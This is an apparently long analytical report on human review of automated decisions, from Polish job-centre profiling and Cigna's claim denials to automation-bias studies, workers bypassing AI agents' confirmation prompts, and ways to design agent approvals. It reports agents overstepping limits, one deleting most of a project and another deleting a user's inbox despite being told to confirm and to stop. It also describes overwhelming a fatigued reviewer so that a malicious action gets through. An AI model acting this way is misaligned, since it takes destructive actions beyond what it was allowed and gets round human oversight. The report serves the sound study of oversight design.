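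Early statistics showed that Polish clerks profiling unemployed people overrode the computer's category in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. The share later remained below 4%. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision in detail, and they feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. They had to justify a category only when it differed from the computer's. The rules also made categories difficult to change, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute.

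Clerks seem to have agreed with the computer despite their doubts about it. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which drew on interviews, documents and statistics, also found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it.

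The override rate misses some of the disagreement. Some clerks got the category they wanted by changing the answers they typed in, so the records show the clerk and the computer in agreement. Not all of these changes corrected errors. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) describes clerks sometimes adjusting the category to what the unemployed person hoped for.

We don't know how many errors the clerks let through, because nobody established the right category for each person. The law required help to match people's needs, but an internal ministry report shows that officials tuned the formula to put about 20% of people in one category, 60% in the next and 20% in the last. If, for example, the computer put 10% of people in the wrong category, clerks who overrode it in 1% of cases could have openly corrected at most 10% of those errors. At an override rate of 4%,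 they could have corrected at most 40%.

Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018, and the government later abolished it. The ruling was about who had the power to decide which personal data the system used, not about the clerks' reviews.

### Cigna's claim denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna signed denials faster than anyone could read a medical file. In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents about the company's PxDx system. The software flags a claim if the patient's diagnosis isn't on Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for that test or treatment, and a company doctor then signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed in batches without opening the patients'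 files.

Proper reviews would have cost Cigna more than they saved. Former executives said that denying a claim through the usual review by a nurse and then a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Officials expected this to produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, which is about $135 per denial and less than a proper review would have cost at $200 per claim.

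Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said that these decisions come after treatment, so they don't prevent anyone from receiving care.

A 1.2-second review can hardly be meaningful, but a denial can be correct even if nobody read the file. ProPublica describes an incorrect denial, in which Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then read the same records and found the test necessary. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial.

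Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, they accuse the company of denying claims en masse "without meaningful medical review". In March 2025, the judge allowed the case to proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, while permitting the patients to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also agreed with Cigna that three of the patients had no standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

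Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also mentions a parallel class action in Connecticut. On 30 October the plaintiffs asked the California court to let them represent 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). Under the timetable both sides proposed in August, arguments about that request would continue until March 2027, so a ruling on whether the reviews were lawful is probably far off.

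### Experiments on hiring and lending

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who used the fair AI made choices that were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the result.

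Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) of the University of Washington ran a similar test in *No Thoughts Just AI*, with 528 people recruited online. Participants chose which applicants to interview for 16 kinds of job. They compared equally qualified white and non-white men, along with a weaker candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants did too, and when its bias was severe they followed it in up to 90% of cases. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against the stereotype for the job.

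Both studies used a type of error that is hard to see in a single case. If two applicants are equally good, choosing either one is defensible, so the bias is visible only across many choices. Suppose a biased tool prefers the white applicant in seven out of ten such pairs. A fair tool would have about a 17% chance of preferring the white applicant at least that often, so a manager who has seen only ten recommendations has little reason for suspicion. Someone with the records of several hundred would spot the problem easily. These results therefore support checking a tool's statistics more than telling individual managers to be more alert.

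### Experiments with doctors

A reviewer can spot a wrong medical recommendation from a single case. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category when the suggestion was correct and when it was wrong. The last column combines the two rates for a set with 12 wrong suggestions in 40.

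| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who copied every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The less experienced radiologists did worse, because they accepted most of the wrong suggestions and rejected some of the correct ones. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

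In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. Half could consult sound advice from ChatGPT, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, it averaged about 28 points in each of them.

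These doctors had about twelve minutes per case and some preparation, and the wrong advice still misled them. But the trial was small and used written cases, whereas a doctor with a patient in the room can ask another question or order a test.

### When a reviewer improves on the machine

A reviewer can make a machine's results worse by rejecting correct recommendations. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, the accuracy after review is:

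accuracy = *a* × (1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with the right answer, and *s* is the share of correct recommendations that she spoils. Where each case has only one right answer, *s* is the same as the false-alarm rate. But *c* can be lower than the catch rate, because someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis may choose another wrong one. Review raises accuracy only if

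*c* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If the machine is right 90% of the time, the reviewer raises accuracy only if she corrects errors at more than nine times the rate at which she spoils correct answers. If she corrects 45% of the errors, she must spoil less than 5% of the correct answers. If the machine is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to less than half a percent. A better machine therefore makes the reviewer's job harder, even before she becomes complacent. But like d′, the formula counts every error equally, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth having if she prevents the worst errors.

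*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations, but better than people alone by 0.64. Adding AI to a person's work therefore usually improved the results more than adding a person to the AI's work.

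The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people recognised fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when to ignore the AI's advice.

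Vaccaro and colleagues' experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI systems have improved a lot since then, so reviewers are probably more skilled than the AI at fewer tasks today. Most of the experiments also tested only one way of dividing the work, in which people saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision.

### Three reasons for agreeing with a machine

A reviewer may accept a wrong recommendation because they trust the machine, lack the time or authority to judge the case, or expect trouble for disagreeing. The records look the same in all three situations, but an employer could tell them apart by asking reviewers in confidence what they would have decided. Those who trust the machine would still agree with it, those without time would have no opinion, and those who fear trouble would disagree.

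The experiments with doctors are the best evidence that reviewers accept AI suggestions out of trust, because participants could reject any suggestion without a supervisor penalising them. But trust isn't always a bias. A radiologist who is unsure about an image and has just seen ten correct suggestions in a row has good reason to accept the eleventh. Accepting it is automation bias only if she overlooks evidence against it.

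Cigna's case is mainly evidence that reviewers need time and information. Nobody can weigh a claim in 1.2 seconds without the patient's file, however sceptical they are of the software. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases, which may have discouraged them from slowing down. ProPublica does not report any penalties for clearing cases slowly.

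The Polish clerks lacked time as well, but their case is the clearest evidence that rules can discourage disagreement. They could accept a recommendation without explanation but had to justify in writing any decision to reject one, and perhaps defend it later. UnitedHealth, another American insurer, has faced a similar accusation in a lawsuit. Its subsidiary naviHealth used an algorithm to predict how many days of rehabilitation a patient would need. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents show a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. On a twenty-day prediction, 1% is less than five hours. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not decide coverage, but such a tight target would leave employees little room to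 depart from its predictions.

Laboratory studies can easily exaggerate the role of trust, since their participants have no boss, backlog or performance target. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the Polish system, makes this criticism of earlier research, which concentrated on people's cognitive limits. It found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology all affected how clerks oversaw the algorithm. In interviews for the Joint Research Centre's study, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, so some may have followed discriminatory advice because avoiding discrimination wasn't their main aim.

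A remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. A course on automation bias would not have helped Polish clerks who already thought the tool was useless, and abolishing written justifications would not have helped the radiologists, who didn't have to write any.

### Where review caught errors

One of the best examples comes from child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers could also draw on what the caller had said and on the family's records. Requiring approval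 evidently doesn't stop all reviewers from overriding errors, at least when they have strong evidence and a child may be in danger.

Insurance appeals also give the reviewer independent information and a reason to look at it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that private Medicare plans, which insure mostly older Americans, denied 3.2 million requests for care in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 80% figure can't be applied to all denials. The successful appeals alone amount to roughly one in ten of all denials. Some of these reversals may have resulted from new paperwork, and many of the original denials may not have involved an algorithm.

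Radiologists working with AI did better in a Swedish breast screening trial than the mammography experiment would suggest. The trial, MASAI, included about 106,000 women (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). For half of them, an AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. For the other half, two radiologists read every image without AI. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, and the AI group had almost the same rate of false alarms with 44% less reading. The trial shows that radiologists can work well with an AI that directs more of their attention to the images most likely to show cancer. It doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes they corrected, because there was no group in which the AI decided alone.

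## Do prompts and restrictions drive workers to unmonitored tools?

Workers who are tired of confirmation prompts can stop paying attention to them, switch them off, or move the work to a tool that their employer can't see. Many users of coding agents switch the prompts off. It is much less clear that prompts push people towards personal tools, since workers who use these usually say that they have no approved tool, that the approved one is worse, or that they need to work faster.

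### Workarounds before AI agents

The idea that security measures can use up people's patience predates AI agents. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. The employees weighed the effort a rule required against its benefits to themselves and the company. The researchers concluded that people comply up to a limit, which they call the compliance budget, and that compliance falls beyond it. They advise employers to use this budget where compliance matters most.

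In Herley's argument, described earlier, rational users weigh the effort each piece of security advice takes against its benefits. If they also have a limited budget for security work, the demands compete with each other. Suppose the accounts clerk will put up with 25 minutes of security work a day, and passwords and remote logins already take ten. Reading her forty prompts properly takes another twenty, so she will skimp on something. She might read every prompt but ignore the rule against putting company data into a public chatbot, because obeying it would take still more time. Prompts could therefore increase unsanctioned AI use even if nobody used a personal tool to avoid them.

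In *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014) analysed interviews with 118 employees of a multinational company and counted how many mentioned each kind of trouble with security.

| Problem | Interviewees | Example of a workaround |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures blocked the main task | 53 | Asking a sender to change a file's extension so that it gets through |
| The secure way was slower | 47 | Moving a file on an unencrypted memory stick, then deleting it |
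| IT support was slow | 38 | Using a colleague's login for months while waiting for access |
| There were too many passwords | 37 | Writing them down |
| People couldn't get information in time | 28 | Letting a colleague into one's email during a month's absence |

All 118 employees knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Kirlappos and colleagues use the term "shadow security" for the measures that security-conscious employees improvise when they find the official ones unworkable. These measures may protect less than employees think. Deleting a file from a memory stick, for instance, doesn't reliably erase it. A worker who removes the client's name before pasting a contract into a public chatbot may similarly overestimate how well this protects the information.

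Workarounds also spread. The employee who described the file-extension trick had learned it from someone else, and line managers often went along with such practices because they valued productivity too. Eight interviewees felt that the company ignored the security problems they reported.

The counts come from volunteers at one company who responded to a newsletter, so the results don't show how common each problem is elsewhere. The measures interviewees got around were also mostly ones that stopped or delayed their work, and a confirmation prompt that takes one click to dismiss is a smaller obstacle.

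Barcode checks in hospitals are closer to confirmation prompts. Before giving a drug, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the packaging, and the computer raises an alert if they don't match the order. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) drew on observations of nurses, staff interviews and records from five American hospitals. The researchers found 15 kinds of workaround with 31 kinds of cause. In one month's records from four of the hospitals, nurses gave 10.3% of medications without a confirming scan.

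Some of the workarounds look a lot like the ways people deal with an agent's prompts. Nurses turned off the alarms. When a high-risk drug needed a second nurse's confirmation, that nurse sometimes gave it without looking. Some staff attached copies of patients' barcodes to a doorjamb or a belt ring and scanned those, which left a record of a bedside check that nobody had made. In a later study of electronic medication systems, *I know I shouldn't but …*, nurses sometimes worked from a printed copy of the record and signed the drugs off on the computer beforehand or afterwards. The clerk who exports invoices to her own AI agent and imports the results does much the same.

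But the causes that Koppel and colleagues list include smudged labels, dead batteries, missing wristbands and emergencies. A patient still needs the drug when its label is smudged, so many of the overrides were probably unavoidable. Nurses work around checks that fail or get in the way. It is harder to tell from these studies whether they would also work around a reliable check merely because it was frequent.

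### Switching the prompts off

Anthropic reports direct figures on how many people switch off prompts in its AI agent, Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and by June 2026, 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

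The rules were often very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data just as easily. Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who wrote rules. Almost everyone who wrote a rule let the agent do almost anything if the figures cover all users, but only about half did if they cover just the rule writers.

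The 62% figure is the least informative, because it groups people who once turned off the prompts for listing a folder's contents with people who never see a prompt. The 25% figure is a share of sessions, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of it, and some of them may run the agent on an isolated machine where it can do little damage. Still, hardly anyone can miss the warning in the name of the command-line option for bypass mode, "dangerously-skip-permissions".

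Some people bypass prompts because they are tired of answering them. Others want to leave the agent working while they are away, which even one prompt can prevent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. under automated review. If it had stopped at 10:15 to ask him a question, it would have sat idle for the rest of the night. Removing nine tenths of the prompts would help the tired user a lot, but it would help Zhou only if the agent could work on something else until he answered.

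Anthropic says that fatigue from permission prompts was pushing engineers at Gusto, a technology company that serves small businesses, towards bypassing the checks entirely. The two employees in Vorwerck's article give a milder account. One had seen fatigue slow his team down. The other wanted the speed of bypass mode without its risks, and he still verifies each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic published both accounts to promote automated review, and neither includes figures for how many engineers used bypass mode before or after the change.

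Engineers at Nuro also hated approving prompts, but the company thought it was too dangerous to let them skip permissions. Before Anthropic offered automated review, Zhou began to build his own version. It passed each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. This resembles the shadow security that Kirlappos and colleagues found, in that an employee who couldn't tolerate the official control built a replacement instead of working without one.

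Other users turned off approval prompts or file protections, and some lost their files. Of the 290 reports of agents mishandling files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 105 involved the user's role in approving actions. In 80 of those, the agent's actions went through automatically, typically because the user had turned on a bypass mode. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

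Prompts can also undermine other protections. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, which restricts the files the commands can reach, and ask for permission to leave it when a command fails. According to the study, repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox. A prompt may also offer a standing permission far broader than the task requires. In one of the study's examples, a user tells OpenAI's coding agent to replace a word in one file. The prompt includes an option to allow the command that makes the change without asking again, even though that command could also edit many other files.

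The study's 80 reports are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity doesn't establish that skipping the prompts adds hardly any risk, because the full set of reports covers 13 tools and two years, 83 of the reports describe a weakness that had not demonstrably harmed anyone, and people choose which mishaps to report. The study attributes the use of bypass mode to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer. That is plausible, but accident reports can't show how many of these users would have kept the prompts on if there had been fewer.

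### Why workers say they use personal tools

Evidence on personal tools comes mainly from surveys of how common they are and what people say about them. According to Help Net Security, TrustedTech's respondents mostly understood the risks of unapproved tools but used them anyway because the approved tools did not meet their needs or their employer had not provided any. In the survey the Journal of Accountancy describes, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs.

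Researchers at MIT's Project NANDA found that people like personal tools because they are easy to use and immediately helpful, according to Fortune (2025). Employees can adapt them to their own work without waiting for the company to approve and integrate new software. This complaint is about the wait for new software, which could still take six months to approve even if the company removed every confirmation prompt.

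Deadlines seem to matter too. Rowe reports that 60% of respondents to BlackFog's survey agreed that using unsanctioned tools was worth the security risk if it helped them work faster or meet a deadline. In the same survey, 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option. These answers show what respondents find acceptable, not necessarily why they use the tools.

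Other workers may not want their employer to know they use AI. Help Net Security suggests that some decision-makers avoid approved tools because they don't want anyone to track their activity. Its evidence is indirect, since it found only that decision-makers were more likely than other employees to believe that their organisation monitors AI use. BetaNews' *Shadow AI?* reports that 30% of workers hide their AI use for fear of losing their job, and that others worry about seeming lazy, less competent or as if they were cheating. Someone can hide AI use from a manager while using an approved tool, so these workers aren't necessarily breaking a rule. But approved tools often keep records, which makes a personal account safer for anyone who fears discovery.

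Fewer prompts would not stop workers who don't want to be watched from using unmonitored tools. If an employer replaced prompts with detailed logging, even more of these workers might switch to such tools.

TrustedTech's founder, Julian Hamood, comes closest to blaming friction. He told SecurityBrief US that employees will route around approved tools that are "slower, narrower or more restricted than the alternatives". Frequent prompts make a tool slower, but a weak model or a limit on file uploads would fit his description equally well. He was also interpreting his company's survey, which did not test what makes people leave approved tools.

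### Bans

Nearly a third of employees in TrustedTech's survey said they would keep using AI tools even if workplace rules forbade it and they risked disciplinary action. More than two thirds did not say this, and some of them would presumably stop. Stated intentions are a poor guide to what either group would do, because respondents risk nothing by saying they would defy a hypothetical ban.

A ban can reduce unsanctioned use and still leave the employer knowing less about it. In a hypothetical firm, 50 employees use personal chatbots on their work laptops, where network controls can detect them. After a ban, 20 stop and 30 switch to their phones. The number of users has fallen by two fifths, but the firm's monitoring now shows none, so it may believe that the ban ended unsanctioned use.

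In PagerDuty's survey, 53% of respondents who had used AI tools that may not have been allowed had received informal feedback or guidance to discontinue. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* says that many kept using the tools but gives no number. PagerDuty's headline figure doesn't show how many did, because it counts anyone who has ever used a forbidden tool, including people who stopped after the first warning.

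Many workers also don't know what the rules are. Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives want to discipline employees for shadow AI use, while only 21% of workers recall a warning about AI policy and 34% don't know which tools their employer has approved. A list of approved tools would be a sensible first step for that last group. Discipline is also hard to enforce. Kirlappos and colleagues note that a company can't punish everyone when a large share of the staff breaks a rule, and that a penalty it doesn't enforce has little deterrent effect.

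Not all employees resent restrictions. In Lenovo's survey, 70% said stricter policies on employees' use of AI would reassure them that they and their organisation were protected, according to Help Net Security. An employee could support such a policy and still break it when a deadline is near. The best evidence that a ban can work still comes from a single Australian infrastructure operator that blocked unapproved tools early.

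### Supplying an approved tool

If workers use personal tools because their employer offers none, supplying a good one should lead many of them to switch. The surveys give some reason to expect this, but they don't compare tool use at the same employer before and after it supplies one.

Supplying a tool may not keep every worker off unmonitored ones. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs, but only 22% rely exclusively on tools from their employer. Among those aged 18 to 24, 35% said they were likely to use only personal AI applications, compared with 14% of other employees. Some workers who use outside tools may have permission, and others may work for employers that supply none.

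In BlackFog's survey, 34% of respondents admitted to using free versions of AI tools that their company had approved. A preference for a rival product can't explain this. Their employer may have bought too few licences, they may already have had a personal account and seen no reason to change, or the free account may have come without the company's restrictions. Each explanation has a different remedy, and an employer could find out which one applies by asking.

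Comparing employers that supply AI tools with those that don't would be misleading. A firm may buy a tool because its staff are already enthusiastic users, so unsanctioned use could be higher at firms that supply tools even if supplying them reduces it. Comparing use before and after a large rollout would be better. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees in February. A survey of their personal AI use in January and again in June would have been informative, but Vorwerck's account of the rollout has no such figures.

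### Are prompts a likely cause?

Confirmation prompts may not drive many people to personal tools, because most unsanctioned AI use seems to involve chatbots. Project NANDA's examples are ChatGPT and Copilot, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues found mostly public chatbots at the Australian operators. A chatbot that only returns text takes few actions that need confirmation, so an employee who moves from the company's chatbot to her own is not escaping many prompts.

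The evidence for "most" is interviews and examples, since none of these sources breaks down unsanctioned use by type of tool. BlackFog's survey found unapproved connections to work systems, which suggests that some unsanctioned use goes beyond chat. The objection will also be weaker if more office workers get agents, but it fits what is known about unsanctioned use today.

Moving to a personal tool is also a slow way to avoid prompts. The accounts clerk would need twenty minutes a day to read her forty prompts properly, but she could approve them unread in about forty seconds, or choose "always allow" with one click. If exporting the invoices to her own agent and importing the results takes, say, five minutes a day, she has no reason to switch tools just to avoid the prompts.

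Her calculation changes if the employer forbids standing rules and makes her wait thirty seconds before each Approve button works. The prompts then take her twenty minutes whether she reads them or not, and the personal tool saves her fifteen. So prompts may be most likely to drive people to personal tools at the firms that enforce them most strictly. The same arithmetic applies to a clerk who reads every prompt, so a firm's careful reviewers could be the first to switch. But careful people are probably also the least willing to send supplier data to a personal account.

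The compliance budget suggests that prompts could drive workers to unmonitored tools indirectly. Kirlappos and colleagues argue that frustration with burdensome measures discredits all of a company's security communication, which discourages people from following even the easy rules. An employee who spends her day dismissing pointless prompts might stop taking the chatbot policy seriously, even though using the chatbot triggers no prompts. None of these studies tested this for AI tools.

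### An experiment that would test it

The surveys' published results do not compare personal AI use between workers who see many confirmation prompts and workers who see few. Heavy users see more prompts anyway, so an employer would learn more by assigning the number of prompts at random.

The experiment should randomise whole teams, since colleagues teach each other workarounds. Half of the teams would get a prompt for every change the agent makes, and the other half only for actions that could do serious damage, such as payments and permanent deletions. Within each half, some teams could create standing rules and others could not. Everyone would keep the prompts for dangerous actions, so only the routine prompts would vary. If prompts drive workers to personal AI tools mainly when they have no easier way to avoid the prompts, personal AI use should rise most in the teams with many prompts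 and no standing rules.

Personal use is harder to measure. Detectors and network logs miss personal phones, so the employer would also have to ask, and people may lie to an employer about breaking its rules. One solution is to have each person toss a coin in secret, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" then incriminates nobody. On average, half of all respondents say "yes" because of the coin, so if *y* is the share who say "yes", the share who use personal tools is:

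share = 2*y* − 1

If 65% say "yes", about 30% use personal tools.

The experiment would need about 1,400 workers with many prompts and 1,400 with few to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 35%, even if everybody answered direct questions honestly. If teammates behave alike, the number could easily double, and the coin toss would multiply it by about four. A large company could manage this, and several smaller ones could pool their results. The experiment should also run for months, because a compliance budget might take time to run out.

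Anthropic's change of default offers an easier test. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Team plan started under automated review unless someone had chosen another default, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. If prompts drive people to personal tools, the use of such tools should have fallen at companies on the Team plan relative to those on the Enterprise plan. But the two groups probably differ in size and in how strictly they control software, so their use of personal tools may have been changing at different rates anyway. The new default would also have made little difference to developers who already used bypass mode, since they saw few prompts.

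## Which actions should be put to a person, and which decided another way?

Employers can reduce the number of confirmation prompts people see in five main ways. They can limit what the agent is able to do, ask only about actions with serious consequences, ask once about a whole plan, set rules in advance, or have a model review each action. All five let some actions run before a person has seen them. How much protection a firm loses depends on how many harmful actions the person would have stopped, and in the largest experiment described earlier, people stopped few of them.

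### Attention as a limited supply

Asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe if each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares a coding agent that asks its user to approve five actions a day with one that asks about five hundred. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the second agent's user may be approving everything, including the one action that matters, even though most people would call that agent safer because its user checks more.

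Turan simulated this with 125 agent actions, 83 of which Turan had judged too risky to run without asking. Software gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to an imaginary reviewer. Her reliability, meaning her chance of stopping a dangerous action, depended on *n*, the number of requests she had already handled:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

If her capacity, *C*, is 25, she catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points per request until it reaches 20%, after 65 requests in total.

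| Capacity *C* | Safest share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that run at that share | Dangerous actions that run if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which isn't based on measurements of real people. If a reviewer caught the same share of harmful actions however many she saw, sending her more would always be safer. The curve also assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The best shares in the table are high because two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so a good threshold had to send about that proportion to the reviewer. In an office where one action in 2,000 is harmful, the best share would be far smaller.

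An attacker could exploit a reviewer's limited capacity by burying a malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a cautious guard that sent 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer let the malicious one through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A guard that sent only 26% stopped the malicious action every time until there were about 100 harmless ones.

### An example with 200 actions

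Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, 2 of them harmful. If a person has to approve all 200 and catches 10% of the harmful ones, she stops one every five days. Now suppose a filter sends her only a few suspicious actions, including 83% of the harmful ones, and she catches 60% of those because she has time to read them. She then stops 2 × 0.83 × 0.6, or about one a day. The harmful actions that the filter misses, about 0.34 a day, run without review.

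The 83% is Anthropic's figure for its own automated review, which also flagged 0.4% of harmless actions. The 60% is an assumption, but the filter helps as long as her catch rate rises from 10% to just over 12% (10/83). The gain could still be small. At 17%, the early rate of Anthropic's testers, she would stop only 0.28 a day. If she already caught 60% without the filter, adding it would reduce the number she stops from 1.2 to 1 a day.

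| Arrangement | Requests she reads per day | Reading time at 30 seconds each | Harmful actions stopped per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| She approves every action | 200 | 100 minutes | 0.2 |
| The filter asks her about suspicious actions | 2.5 | Just over a minute | 1.0 |
| The filter blocks suspicious actions itself | 0 | None | 1.7 |

The last row shows that the filter stops more harmful actions without her, because she approves 40% of the harmful actions it sends her. But it also blocks 0.8 harmless actions a day that she might have allowed. A person is therefore most useful behind a precise filter when she has information that is unavailable to the filter, such as what she meant by her own instructions.

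### Confining the agent

An agent without access to the bank can't pay the wrong account, even if its user approves the payment. Developers often confine coding agents in a sandbox. By default, OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs with network access turned off, and on a user's own computer it can typically touch only the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A mistaken command to erase the disk could then erase the workspace at most. Confinement works even if nobody recognises the command as harmful, and it stays equally effective however many commands the agent runs.

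A limit is reliable only if it is enforced outside the model. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret. If the agent had lacked permission to delete mail, it couldn't have deleted the messages, however it interpreted her instruction.

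When an employer can't prevent harm, it can sometimes make the harm reversible. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without review, because version control keeps the earlier versions and developers can inspect the changes. An office could have its agent move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown in which the user can cancel, with the option to undo afterwards. These measures protect only against mistakes that someone notices in time. A ten-minute delay wouldn't have helped the accounts clerk in the invented example, because nobody would have discovered the fraud until the real supplier asked for its money.

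Anthropic says that confining an agent requires configuring each new capability, and that a task requiring the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Office agents are harder to confine than coding agents because much of their value comes from access to mail, calendars and customer records. Partial limits are still possible. For its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows connections to expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The clerk's firm could let her agent change anything in a supplier's record except the bank details, which she would enter herself.

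If the sandbox is too restrictive, users may turn it off, as some did when their agents kept asking for permission to leave it. OpenAI's internal configuration requires Codex to stay in the sandbox, so users can't turn it off. This probably works well only if the sandbox already allows most of what they need.

### Sorting actions by consequence

An employer can also reserve approval prompts for actions that could do serious damage. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes how the company did this for Operator, an early browser agent. OpenAI sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it.

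| Type of action | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Searching for shoes | None |
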